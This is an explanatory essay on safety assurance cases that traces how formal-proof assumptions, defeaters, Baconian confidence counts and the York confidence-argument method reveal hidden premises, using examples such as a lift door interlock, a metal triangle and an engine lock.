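# Defeaters and Confidence Arguments: Tracing What an Assurance Case Assumes

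## What an assurance case is and where a proof's assumptions enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The people who build or run the system write the case, and regulators, customers and independent assessors read it to decide whether the system is fit for service. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) limits the argument to a defined application in a defined environment, so a case for signalling equipment on a rural line does not cover the same equipment in a metro tunnel.

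Before assurance cases, developers assured systems by producing the evidence that guidelines listed. The computer scientist John Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, takes as his example DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software and give no explicit rationale for them. The lack of a rationale is tolerable while new aircraft resemble old ones, but it becomes a problem when they differ, because nobody can check whether the reasons behind an objective still apply. An assurance case states the reasons. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare it with a trial, where fingerprints and witnesses are evidence but a lawyer still has to explain to the jury why they bear on the charge.

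### A small case in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing these arguments. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) uses an example small enough to describe in words.

The rectangle at the top is a goal, and it holds the top claim, "the control system is acceptably safe". Two more goals support it: that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard, and that they built the software with rigour appropriate to those hazards. The parallelogram below the hazard goal is a strategy, which describes the reasoning step, here arguing over the three identified hazards one at a time. The strategy leads to three further goals, one each for H1, H2 and H3. Each of these has a circle under it, a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. For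 H2, a catastrophic hazard, the evidence is a fault tree analysis (a calculation of how component failures combine) that puts the hazard's probability below one in a million per year. For H3, a lesser hazard, another fault tree gives less than one in a thousand. For H1, the circle says only "formal verification".

Arrows with solid heads show support, and arrows with hollow heads attach the remaining elements: context, justifications and assumptions. Context gives the information needed to interpret a goal or strategy, and here it includes the list of hazards the analysts found. A justification, an oval marked J, explains a choice, such as why one in a million is an acceptable figure. An assumption, an oval marked A, is what the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The standard's example, that the analysts have identified all credible hazards,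 would fit this case well.

A diagram of the argument lets a sceptical reader point to the part they doubt, but, as the standard itself warns, drawing the argument doesn't make it a good one.

### What the proof establishes, and what it leaves out

A formal proof is a derivation, usually one that a computer has checked, of a conclusion about a mathematical model from given premises. Rushby leaves his hazards unnamed, so suppose the control system runs a lift, and H1 is the car moving away from a floor while a landing door is open. Each of the $n$ landing doors has a switch. Write $c_i(t)$ for "door $i$ is closed at time $t$", $s_i(t)$ for "the switch on door $i$ signals closed at time $t$", and $m(t)$ for "the motor is on at time $t$". The proof takes one hypothesis about the switches:

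$$s_i(t) \Rightarrow c_i(t) \quad \text{for every door } i \text{ and every time } t$$

From the control program, the engineers derive that the motor is on only if every switch signals closed:

$$m(t) \Rightarrow s_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge s_n(t)$$

Put together, the two lines give the theorem:

$$m(t) \Rightarrow c_1(t) \wedge \dots \wedge c_n(t)$$

In words, the motor never runs while a landing door is open. For a real program, most of the work goes into the middle line, which has to hold on every possible run. Even if the engineers do that work faultlessly, there are still four places where the theorem may fail to apply to the actual lift.

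The most visible assumption is the theorem's stated hypothesis. If a switch jams and signals "closed" while the door is ajar, the hypothesis is false and the motor starts. Anyone who reads the theorem can see that it depends on the switches.

The assumption that the model is faithful to the real system is harder to see. All three lines use the same $t$, which means the program reads the switches and starts the motor at the same instant. A real controller reads the switches, computes, and starts the motor a moment later, and somebody can force a door open in between. By using a single $t$, the engineers assumed zero delay without writing it as a hypothesis. A proof premise is therefore anything the proof takes as given, whether the engineers wrote it as a hypothesis or built it into the model.

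The case also assumes that the specification is adequate, meaning that the theorem is about the right thing. The theorem is about the motor, while H1 is about the car. If the brake is worn, the car can sink away from the landing with the motor off and the door open, and the theorem will still be true.

Finally, the program that checked the proof may have a bug and accept an invalid step. The theorem can't support trust in the prover or checker, so the assurance case has to support it separately.

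Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, addresses similar issues by splitting assurance into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification satisfies the requirements given the assumptions, and the implementation satisfies the specification given the assumptions. Proof can provide much of the evidence for the last two claims because they compare one document with another, whereas the first two compare documents with the customer's intent and the world. Rushby adds that engineers need further evidence that the automated tools can be trusted and that the formal texts mean what people take them to mean.

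Some evidence suggests that the gaps matter in practice. Rushby wrote in 2017 that investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although some had implicated flawed requirements, which he would call specifications. This is only suggestive, because DO-178C is a set of development guidelines and doesn't guarantee that anyone proved anything. But Rushby also cites published accounts of faults in formally verified systems, and he reads them as showing that verification removes one class of fault and leaves others.

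### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

The lift theorem follows from its premises with certainty, but the step from the theorem to "this lift will not leave the floor with a door open" is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls reasoning defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, which means that the premises support the conclusion but could be true while the conclusion is false.

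The word "defeasible" comes from law. H. L. A. Hart used it in the late 1940s for cases such as a contract that meets the standard definition but is undone by special circumstances. Roderick Chisholm carried the idea into the theory of knowledge, and from 1967 John Pollock developed it into a theory of reasons and what defeats them. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock gives the example of a wall that looks grey. Its look is a good reason to believe that it is grey, until one learns that the wall is white and the light is dim. He also gives a test that separates defeasible arguments from deductive ones. Anyone who gives up the conclusion of a deductive argument must give up a premise too. But someone who has concluded from seeing many white swans that all swans are white can drop that conclusion after meeting a black swan in Australia and keep every premise, since the earlier swans were still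 white.

For Pollock, a defeater is information that can force such a withdrawal. In the lift example, a mechanic's discovery that a switch is jammed is a defeater. The theorem is still true, because it was conditional on the switches working, and the engineers did prove it. But we can no longer infer "H1 is gone" from "the engineers verified the controller".

Assurance engineers use the word a little differently. They write defeaters down in advance, as reasons for doubt that may turn out to be groundless, so for them a defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. (Many authors sort defeaters into rebutting, undermining and undercutting ones, according to what they attack.) Goodenough and colleagues give the underlying inference this form:

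> if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody ever has a complete list of exceptions. A defeater is a way for the argument to go wrong, and Rushby likens it to a hazard, which is a way for the system to go wrong.

Goodenough and colleagues disagree with Rushby about what a finished assurance case should look like. They hold that its argument is in general defeasible, whereas Rushby wants every credible objection worked into the argument until the conclusion follows deductively, so that any remaining doubt is about the premises. The disagreement matters less for a proof inside a case, because on either view someone has to write out how H1 could remain despite formal verification, and then find reasons to believe that none of these possibilities holds.

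### Three questions about an assumption

It is easy to run together three things one might want to know about an assumption:

1. Has anyone written it down?
2. Which claims does it reach?
3. Would the top claim fall without it?

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which proposes GSN as an aid when a system changes, says that assumptions in existing safety cases are often implicit and that the links between parts of a case are hard to see. If an assumption about the door switches is implicit, an engineer who replaces them with a cheaper model can't look it up in the case.

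In GSN, an assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument below it, so the author need not repeat it. If the assumption is false, though, the claims that lose support may be the ones above it. The strategy in the example assumes that the analysts found every credible hazard. If they missed a fourth, the three goals below the strategy can still be true, since H1, H2 and H3 may be fully controlled. But the claims above the strategy lose their support, because the unlisted hazard could still cause harm.

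Rushby complains more broadly that GSN leaves the exact meaning of its assumption and context nodes unclear. He also doubts that assumptions are very different from other supporting claims, since a claim depends on all of its supporting claims being true. Some assumptions do seem special because other claims make no sense without them. For example, "$x/y > 3$" is meaningless unless $y \neq 0$. His compromise is to interpret each supporting claim as if those listed before it in the same step were true, which also prevents two claims from supporting each other circularly.

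Whether the top claim would fall is something one can test, if the argument is in a form that a prover can handle. Rushby gives each premise $p$ a switch $d_p$, which stands for a defeater, and replaces the premise with

$$\neg d_p \Rightarrow p$$

With the switch off, $p$ is available as before. A reviewer who doubts $p$ turns the switch on and runs the prover again. If the prover can no longer derive safety, the assumption is load-bearing: without it the top claim loses its support. (The system may be safe all the same. The case has merely stopped giving a reason to think so.)

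He tries this on the control system. Reviewers worry that H2 and H3 might occur together, so the developers add the joint hazard as a fourth item, with a premise that whatever handles H2 and H3 separately also handles them jointly. A reviewer activates the defeater for that premise, which switches the premise off, and the derivation of safety fails. The developers then point out, as separate support, that a similar system has already coped with a similar hazard. The derivation now succeeds even though the doubtful premise is still off. That premise is still written down and still bears on the claim about the joint hazard, but the derivation no longer depends on it.

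Then the reviewers doubt the similarity as well, and safety can again no longer be derived. The parties finally agree on a constraint that at most one of the two doubts is correct, which allows them to derive safety. This constraint is a new premise, and it is false if one oversight could undermine both lines of support.

### A proof in a single circle

Rushby's test works only on premises that a reviewer can switch off, which makes the circle under H1 a problem. He includes H1 in his formal version of the case on the basis that somebody has verified it, but the premises of that verification appear nowhere in the example. A reviewer can therefore switch off the reasoning about joint hazards, but not any premise about the landing-door contacts.

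GSN's grammar encourages this. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's rules, a solution makes no claim and its text is a noun phrase. A noun phrase such as "Formal verification of the door controller" doesn't state the proof's conditions. The engineers have shown that H1 is gone if the switches signal correctly, the delay is negligible, and stopping the motor stops the car, but the diagram shows a circle under the claim that H1 is gone, without those conditions.

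An assessor can find the hypothesis about the switches by opening the proof files. But a hypothesis in a file isn't an assumption in the GSN sense, so the scope rule doesn't apply to it and no arrow connects it to any goal. If a second proof relies on the same switches, the diagram shows two circles that look independent, even though a bad batch of switches would undermine both.

Rushby's remedy is to break large items of evidence into smaller ones and join them with explicit reasoning. For the lift, the claim that H1 is gone would then rest on several goals. One would be the theorem about the controller, with the proof as its evidence. Another would be that the switches report correctly, with test and inspection records as evidence. This would make the case longer, and a real case already runs to thousands of pages. An engineer can copy the hypothesis about the switches into the case as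 a goal because it is a line in the proof, but the zero delay has no line of its own, so somebody has to read the model and notice it.

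## A triangle and an engine lock: listing the doubts around a proof

Eliminative argumentation makes that kind of noticing routine. To support a claim, the case's author lists the reasons to doubt it and removes them one by one. For example, the author would list "The motor may start a moment after the program reads the switches", and that doubt would stay open until somebody answered it. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method between 2012 and 2015 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and BlackBerry QNX used it for the 2018 certification of its operating system.

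### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he isn't British, wherever he was born. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. If Harry was born in London, he may well be British, but the argument can no longer use a birth in Bermuda to show it. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim, which relies on an unstated rule that everyone born in Bermuda is a British citizen. The rule is wrong for the children of foreigners who hadn't legally settled there. If Harry's parents were such foreigners, the evidence is still true and he may still be British by some other route, but this argument doesn't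 show it.

Toulmin called the unstated rule a warrant. Goodenough and colleagues call it an inference rule and write it into the argument so that people can challenge it.

In the lift example, the claim is that hazard H1 is gone and the evidence is the proof about the controller. A report of the car moving off with a door open would rebut the claim. Finding that the engineers had verified last year's version of the program would undermine the evidence. A worn brake would undercut the inference. Most of the premises hidden in the proof would also undercut the inference if they were false.

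### Bacon, bees and a count of doubts

The idea that confidence should come from removing doubts goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 dismissed simply listing favourable instances. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016), a critical study for NASA, traces the idea from Bacon to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised it in the twentieth century. Cohen illustrated it with Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. The bees might have been following the card's smell, which a trial with the smell changed could rule out but a thousand returns to the same card could not. In what Cohen called eliminative induction, a hypothesis gains support with each new kind of circumstance it survives, and repeating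 the same trial adds nothing.

Goodenough and colleagues turn this into a count. If a case lists $n$ reasons for doubt and $i$ of them have been removed, the claim has a Baconian probability of $i|n$, pronounced "$i$ out of $n$". This isn't a fraction, so $2|4$ doesn't reduce to $1|2$, because $2|4$ leaves two doubts and $1|2$ leaves one. And $0|4$ means only that nobody has removed any of the four doubts yet, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means the claim is false.

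They show the difference with a program made of four basic blocks (stretches of code with one way in and one way out). The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that it shows up every time the block runs. One test runs three of the blocks without error. If one block in a thousand has such an error, the test raises the probability that the program is free of them from about 0.996 to 0.999, so it appears to have achieved very little. The Baconian count goes from $0|4$ to $3|4$, and the remaining doubt is about the block that hasn't been run.

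People who rely on a system also want to know how likely it is to be safe. Goodenough and colleagues put the ordinary probability inside the claim, as in "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then list reasons to doubt that claim.

### Where the doubting stops

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, draw the argument as a confidence map, a diagram of claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters. In one example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguities, but they may have reviewed an old design or done the review badly. The second piece of evidence is a set of logs with no user errors. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or conditions may not have been typical.

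That makes six doubts at the ends of the branches. The general doubts higher up don't count separately, because removing the specific ones removes them too. Goodenough and colleagues treat all but the last two as removed and rate confidence in the claim as $4|6$.

One can also doubt the answers, and then the answers to those doubts. A branch of the confidence map ends when its authors decide that no further doubt is credible. The 2015 version of the method, as Graydon describes it, marks these endpoints in two ways. "OK" marks an inference rule that is a tautology, so nothing could undercut it. "Assumed OK" marks an assumption, made wherever "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". Authors who use the method therefore still make assumptions, but a reviewer can see where each one is and which doubt it is supposed to settle.

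### A schema for using a proof

*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) applies the method to formal proof. The "perfect argument" of the title is the proof, and the paper's schema lists all the conditions outside the proof that must also hold.

The top-level claim is that system $S$ has property $P$. A context node defines "has" by stating how far $P$ may vary and with what confidence it must stay within those limits. The claim has one rebutting defeater, which is that a counterexample exists. The inference rule at this level is that if no counterexample exists, $S$ has $P$, which is true more or less by definition.

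To remove the defeater, the engineers offer a proof of a statement $Q$, which restates $P$ in terms of a model $M$ of the system. The next inference rule therefore has to carry the result from the model to the system. Goodenough and Weinstock label this rule "inference to reality": if $Q$ holds in $M$, then no counterexample exists for $S$. There are three doubts about this step.

1. The proof has a bug. This undermines the evidence, because $Q$ may not hold even in the model.
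2. The model is not credible. This undercuts the inference, because $Q$ may hold in $M$ while $S$ behaves differently.
3. $P$ and $Q$ are not equivalent. This also undercuts the inference, because the engineers may have proved the wrong thing about a perfectly good model.

The doubt about the model divides into three narrower ones. The model's structure or assumed environment may be inconsistent with the system, or its parameters may be, or the engineers may be unable to prove trivial properties of the model, which would suggest that they built it wrongly. The list ends with an inference rule that if $M$ is credible and $Q$ correctly states $P$, then showing $Q$ in the model rules out a counterexample in the system. This rule is safe only if "credible" means faithful in every respect that bears on $Q$, and nearly all the work is then to show that the model is credible.

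All the gaps in the lift proof fit under these doubts. A bug in the prover belongs under the first, the jammed switch and the zero delay under the second, and the mismatch between the motor and the car under the third. But the schema has no separate node for each proof premise. Its node about the model reads "Unless the model is not credible because ...", and somebody still has to read the proof and write in each premise as a separate defeater where the dots are. If nobody writes in the zero delay, the general node covers it in principle, but a reviewer may see that node marked as removed when nobody has thought about delays.

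### The triangle

In Goodenough and Weinstock's first example, $S$ is a physical triangle, which one might imagine cut from sheet metal. Two of its sides are $A = 3$ and $B = 4$, and the claim is that the third side $C$ is 5. The model is a right triangle in a plane with sides of exactly 3 and 4, for which Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$C' = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

Nobody seriously doubts this proof, so the remaining doubt is whether the metal triangle is enough like the ideal one. It might not lie in a plane. Its sides, or the angle between them, might differ too much from those in the model. The other two angles should sum to 90 degrees, which provides a check on the model itself, and a defeater covers the case where they don't.

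The context node defines "$C = 5$" as meaning that $C$ lies within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence. The measurements, also at 99% confidence, are $3 \pm 0.02$ and $4 \pm 0.02$ for the sides and $90 \pm 1$ degrees for the angle $\theta$ between them. Since the angle may not be exactly right, Goodenough and Weinstock replace Pythagoras's theorem with the law of cosines, which holds for any triangle in a plane:

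$$C = \sqrt{A^2 + B^2 - 2AB\cos\theta}$$

They are 99% confident that $C = 5 \pm 0.05$, but only 66% confident that $C$ is within the required $\pm 0.02$. The case for the claim therefore fails, even though nothing is wrong with the proof.

Which measurement is to blame? The following first-order error calculation is not from their slides. It treats the three errors as independent and normally distributed. Near the nominal values, $C$ changes by $3/5$ of any change in $A$, by $4/5$ of any change in $B$, and by $AB/C = 2.4$ for every radian of change in the angle. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so the 99% range for $C$ is

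$$\sqrt{(0.6 \times 0.02)^2 + (0.8 \times 0.02)^2 + (2.4 \times 0.01745)^2} = \sqrt{0.012^2 + 0.016^2 + 0.042^2} \approx 0.046$$

This rounds to the $\pm 0.05$ in the slides, but it gives a confidence of about 73% for $\pm 0.02$, compared with Goodenough and Weinstock's 66%. Rounding and slightly different assumptions about the errors could explain the difference. If the error is normal with a 99% range of $\pm 0.054$, the range also rounds to $\pm 0.05$, and the confidence for $\pm 0.02$ is 66%. Both figures are well below 99%.

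The angle contributes about 81% of the variance, so the right-angle premise matters most, though a geometry textbook marks it only with a small square that readers hardly notice. Halving the error in the angle would reduce the 99% range from $\pm 0.046$ to $\pm 0.029$, while halving the errors in both sides would reduce it only to $\pm 0.043$. But the two sides alone account for $\pm 0.02$, the entire tolerance, so even a perfect right angle would only just meet the claim. Measuring the sides to $\pm 0.01$ and the angle to $\pm 0.4$ degrees would be enough. Goodenough and Weinstock recommend using the analysis this way, to suggest where to strengthen the case.

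The calculation addresses only the doubt about measured values. The law of cosines assumes a flat surface, so warping the sheet changes the real side but not the formula's result. On the Earth's surface, a right triangle with legs of 3,000 and 4,000 kilometres has a third side of about 4,875 kilometres, but the formula gives 5,000, however carefully surveyors measure the legs.

### The engine lock

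Goodenough and Weinstock call their second example more realistic. The claim is that an unauthenticated user cannot start an engine, and the context node specifies a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, with 99% confidence. The engineers model the authentication protocol as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. They then prove that an unauthenticated user can never reach the "start engine" state.

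The same three doubts apply here. The proof may have a bug, the state machine may not be a credible model, and the theorem may fail to express the authentication property. Goodenough and Weinstock offer four claims to support the model's credibility, some stronger than others.

The first is that the current model is a revision of earlier ones in which the engineers could not prove the property. This history is good evidence if the failed proofs exposed faults in the protocol, which the engineers then repaired in both the protocol and the model, because it shows that the proof attempt could fail. But if they only adjusted the model until the proof went through, the history is a reason for suspicion.

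The second claim is that a tool derived the model from the code. If the tool works, this removes a lot of doubt about whether the model matches the program, but much less about whether it matches the environment. Suppose the car unlocks when its key is nearby, and a thief relays the radio signal from a key in the owner's house. The program still behaves as the model predicts, because the code contains nothing about how the signal reached the car.

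The last two claims are that every state can occur and that all internal consistency checks pass. These guard against a theorem that is true only because the model is faulty. If the modeller forgot to draw any route to "start engine", nobody can reach that state, authenticated or not, and the theorem holds for an engine that never starts. Contradictory premises would also make the theorem provable, because anything can be proved from them. None of the four claims addresses another doubt in the same diagram, that the model's transition conditions and frequencies may not match how the engine actually operates.

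The engine example also has a gap higher up. In the general schema, the rebutting defeater is "there is a counterexample", which covers every way the claim could be false. The engine example replaces it with the narrower "the authentication protocol has a defect", and the inference rule becomes "if the protocol has no defects, an unauthenticated user cannot start the engine". That rule is no longer a tautology, because a thief can bypass the protocol by connecting the starter wires by hand, yet the diagram shows no undercutting defeater against it. The example is an illustration on a slide, not a finished safety case, but it shows how easily a doubt can drop out when an author rewords a general node for a particular system.

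We also can't calculate the effect of these doubts the way we can for the triangle. Goodenough and Weinstock remark that they were fortunate to be able to compute how inaccuracies in the triangle model affect the conclusion. They had a formula linking the premises to the result, and measurements of the errors to put into it. The formula is also smooth, so a slightly wrong angle gives a slightly wrong side length. In the state machine, one missing transition, perhaps a service mode that lets a mechanic start the engine without a key, changes the answer from "unreachable" to "reachable", with no partial error in between. Nobody has a measured distribution of the transitions that modellers forget, either.

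Engineers could instead try to support the figure of 0.001 by testing. Graydon reproduces an example from the Institute's 2015 report in which 4,603 random trials without a failure support a failure probability below 0.001 with 99% certainty, since $0.999^{4603} \approx 0.01$. This reasoning works when the trials resemble the demands the system will meet in use. A thief looks for the one sequence that works, so a random sample of ordinary starts is weak evidence of whether the lock would stop him. The tests would also be separate evidence for the claim, and would not measure how far the proof applies to the real engine.

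Suppose somebody then starts the engine without authenticating. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to such counterevidence. The developers can fix the system, restrict the claim, or show that the report was mistaken. Otherwise they must accept less confidence, which may mean adding a new defeater or reopening one marked as removed. They can leave the argument unchanged only if the incident is consistent with a doubt that was already open.

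### Who decides that the list is complete

Goodenough and colleagues never expected a complete list of defeaters, and they concede that most newcomers find the endless supply of doubts disturbing. They answer that safety cases have always been open to revision, and that people have always decided at some point that they had considered enough doubts. Writing the doubts down lets a reviewer inspect that decision.

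They also put the worry into the argument itself. The keypad map has an inference rule that if the designers have mitigated all identified design errors, they have mitigated the entry errors. An undercutting defeater challenges this rule by saying that they may not have identified all the relevant errors. Removing it requires evidence about how the list of errors was drawn up, such as who took part and which past failures they looked at. This is sensible, but in practice the people who write the case, and then their reviewers, have to judge whether that process was good enough.

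Standard lists help to some extent. Goodenough points out that evidence of the same type tends to have the same defeaters. For static analysis, where a tool searches code for errors without running it, the tool may be unable to detect some errors, people may have used it incorrectly, a reviewer may have overlooked a real error among the possible ones it flagged, or some of the code may not have been analyzed. The proof schema is such a list for proofs. With it, an author will remember to ask whether the model is credible, but it can't supply specific doubts such as the service mode or the relayed key signal.

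Goodenough and colleagues call the top score, $n|n$, total confidence, by which they mean that the developer has removed every doubt they identified. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a developer who thinks of one doubt and removes it scores $1|1$, while a more careful developer who thinks of twenty and removes nineteen scores $19|20$.

### What the count leaves out

Even if the list were complete, the count would have a problem, because some doubts matter more than others. Graydon imagines test results offered as evidence that some software meets a safety requirement. One doubt is that the testers ran the wrong version. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Removing either doubt adds the same amount to the count, although hardly anyone would worry about the second.

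The triangle gives a sharper example, using the same first-order calculation as before. The doubt about measured values can be split into three, one for each measurement. An engineer who measures both sides with negligible error removes two of the three doubts, but the 99% range for $C$ is still $\pm 0.042$. An engineer who measures only the angle that well removes just one doubt, yet the range is $\pm 0.020$, about half as wide.

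Cohen had avoided this difficulty. In his system the tests for a given kind of hypothesis come in a fixed order, roughly from the most to the least likely to refute it, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that reaches the third test has therefore passed everything that one stuck at the second has passed, so it makes sense to rank it higher. Graydon's main objection is that Goodenough and colleagues keep the notation but drop the order. Cohen's numbers are ranks, which one can compare within a single series of tests but cannot add. Goodenough and colleagues use theirs as quantities, and add them in the basic-block example. Besides the four doubts about the blocks, they count one about the inference rule, which they have removed, and three about the test evidence, all still open, so the total is $4|8$. But one of the open doubts is that the results may not be for the current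 system. If they aren't, the three blocks that the test seemed to clear are in doubt again.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2012, writing that the number ought to reflect how likely or important each defeater is and promising further work. Later, as Graydon reports, they argued that weights were not essential, because a developer wouldn't pad a case with trivial doubts any more than with trivial hazards. Graydon replies that honest analysts can also end up with different counts, and he can illustrate this with their own four-block program, which has only two paths through it. After the same single test, someone who lists one doubt per path scores $1|2$, while someone who lists one per block scores $3|4$. He allows that defeaters might be similar enough in practice for the count to be useful, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

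Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, agree that arithmetic on Baconian values is meaningless, and they suggest a more modest use. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how strongly evidence favours a claim from how much of the relevant evidence anyone has gathered. Grigorova and Maibaum would use the Baconian approach for the second, as one value among several. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, still lists the inability to account for defeaters as a limitation of quantitative methods, and in his own method assessors state their belief in phrases such as "very high".

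Goodenough and colleagues find the denominator "not so interesting" and tell readers to look at the doubts that remain. This is good advice, because the notation gives only counts. An assessor of the metal triangle learns very little from $2|3$ compared with reading that nobody has measured the angle to better than one degree.

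## The York method: a confidence argument beside the safety argument

The accuracy of the measurement of the metal triangle's angle is a fact about the evidence, not about the triangle. In 2011, safety cases commonly put both kinds of fact into one argument, so "the brake holds the car" might stand next to "the brake tester was qualified". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposed writing two arguments instead. Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly, two of its four authors, worked at the University of York, and a third, Patrick Graydon, later criticised the Baconian count.

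They blame a loose rule for what goes into a safety case. Authors include anything that might be relevant to safety, which could be almost anything. Test results alone raise several worries, from gaps in the test cases to mistakes by the testers. An author who answers all these worries in the main diagram has to put claims about test plans and staff training among the claims about hazards. Readers then can't easily follow the argument from evidence to hazard, and may overlook a missing step.

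The York method sets stricter rules for the safety argument. Every goal must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, and everything in the argument must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Documents such as test reports may appear only as evidence or context. The reasons for trusting the safety argument go into a separate confidence argument.

### Black squares on the links

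Each link in a GSN argument implies a claim. Linking two hazard goals to "the system is acceptably safe" implies that dealing with those two hazards is enough. Attaching a hazard list as context implies that it is the right list, and placing a circle under a goal implies that the evidence supports the goal. Hawkins and colleagues mark such a link, whether it is for inference, context or evidence, with a small black square called an assurance claim point. The square's label leads to a confidence argument for that link.

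Whether context or evidence is appropriate is a separate issue from whether it is trustworthy. A design document with no errors is trustworthy, but it isn't appropriate if it describes last year's model. A document that describes the right model may still be full of errors. When version 3 of GSN adopted claim points in 2021, it allowed squares on elements as well as on links. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses the square on the link for appropriateness and the square on the element for trustworthiness.

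### Assurance deficits

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. For example, a developer may claim that a function always returns a value although nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The missing analysis might confirm the claim, or it might find a loop and refute it. Hawkins and colleagues value deficits partly because these gaps show where to look for counter-evidence.

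The confidence argument for a claim point has to show that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. To show that a deficit is acceptable, the author can argue that significant counter-evidence is unlikely, or that the rest of the safety argument is not very sensitive to the deficit. The paper's text lists both arguments, but its diagram requires only one. If one is enough, an author can accept a deficit that would ruin the whole case merely by judging that significant counter-evidence is unlikely.

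If neither ground is convincing, the author can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add independent evidence to the safety argument, or gather more evidence for the confidence argument. Because nobody can eliminate every deficit, Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on each one to reflect its risk. Experts estimate that risk from how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would damage the safety argument.

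### The insulin pump

The worked example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the argument addresses five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. One of the context elements is the pump's design documentation, with a claim point on its link. If the documents don't describe the real pump, the safety argument may not apply to it.

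The confidence argument at this point first addresses whether the design document is trustworthy. Hawkins and colleagues consider two deficits, that the word processor may have corrupted the text and that the case may cite the wrong version. They work out an answer only to the first. Users have reported no such faults, so counter-evidence is unlikely. Testing the real pump would also reveal an error in the document, so the argument isn't very sensitive to one.

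The next question is whether the document is appropriate. A patient might alter the pump, which would make the document's description wrong. They answer that patients are generally responsible, that nobody has reported tampering, and that the pump's consistency checks would probably detect a change and raise an alarm.

These answers are reasonable, but they depend on facts recorded elsewhere. Testing will reveal an error in the document only if the testers know from another source what the pump should do. If they take the expected results from the faulty document, a pump built to match it will pass the tests. A patient who alters the pump may also disable the checks.

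### Where a proof's premises would go

The 2011 paper's examples include no formal proof, but the lift proof fits its structure well. The main claim of the safety argument would be that the car never leaves a floor with a landing door open. As in Rushby's remedy, two goals would support this claim, one for the theorem about the controller and one for the reliability of the switches. The premises would then go in four different places.

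| What the engineers take for granted | Where the York method records it | What somebody has to argue there |
|---|---|---|
| A switch signals "closed" only if its door is closed | A goal in the safety argument | The inspected switches are like the installed ones |
| The program reads the switches and starts the motor at the same instant | A claim point on the link to the controller model, which is context | The model is faithful enough despite the real delay |
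| Stopping the motor stops the car | A claim point on the inference from the two goals to the claim about the car | The car has no other way to move |
| The proof checker accepts only valid steps | A claim point on the proof | The checker is reliable, and the engineers ran it on the right version |

This improves on a single circle labelled "formal verification", and two proofs that rely on the same switches can now point to the same goal. The premise about the brake can also become a goal, since "the brake holds the car" is a claim about part of the system.

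An author can defend the model by citing the modeller's experience, so the zero delay is as easy to miss here as under the general node in Goodenough and Weinstock's schema.

Suppose somebody does think of the delay and finds that the motor responds to a switch 50 milliseconds late. If a door opens just as the car starts, the motor will keep running for another 50 milliseconds, so the theorem is not true of the real lift. But a car accelerating from rest at 1 metre per second squared covers only $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00125$ metres in that time, a little over a millimetre. The author could reasonably accept the deficit because the safety argument is not very sensitive to it.

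That answer assumes that the car stops when the motor does, so a worn brake would undermine both the answer and the inference about the car. To deal with problems like this, Hawkins and colleagues want the overall confidence argument to cover whether separate lines of argument share a deficit, and to explain where strong evidence in one place makes up for weak evidence in another. But the notation doesn't help anyone find the shared deficit, so somebody has to read the confidence arguments behind two different black squares and notice that both depend on the brake.

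### Crossing out what a challenge defeats

A confidence argument gives reasons for trusting a safety argument. GSN had no symbol for reasons against trusting one until 2021, when version 3 added one in its dialectic extension. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a goal or a piece of evidence can now challenge any element or link. A dashed line with an open arrowhead represents the challenge. If the challenge succeeds, a cross marks the defeated element or link. Other goals and evidence can challenge the challenge in the same way.

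It is useful to be able to challenge a link as well as a goal. In the lift example, a report of a jammed switch challenges the goal about the switches. A worn brake leaves both original goals true, so that challenge belongs on the link between those goals and the claim about the car.

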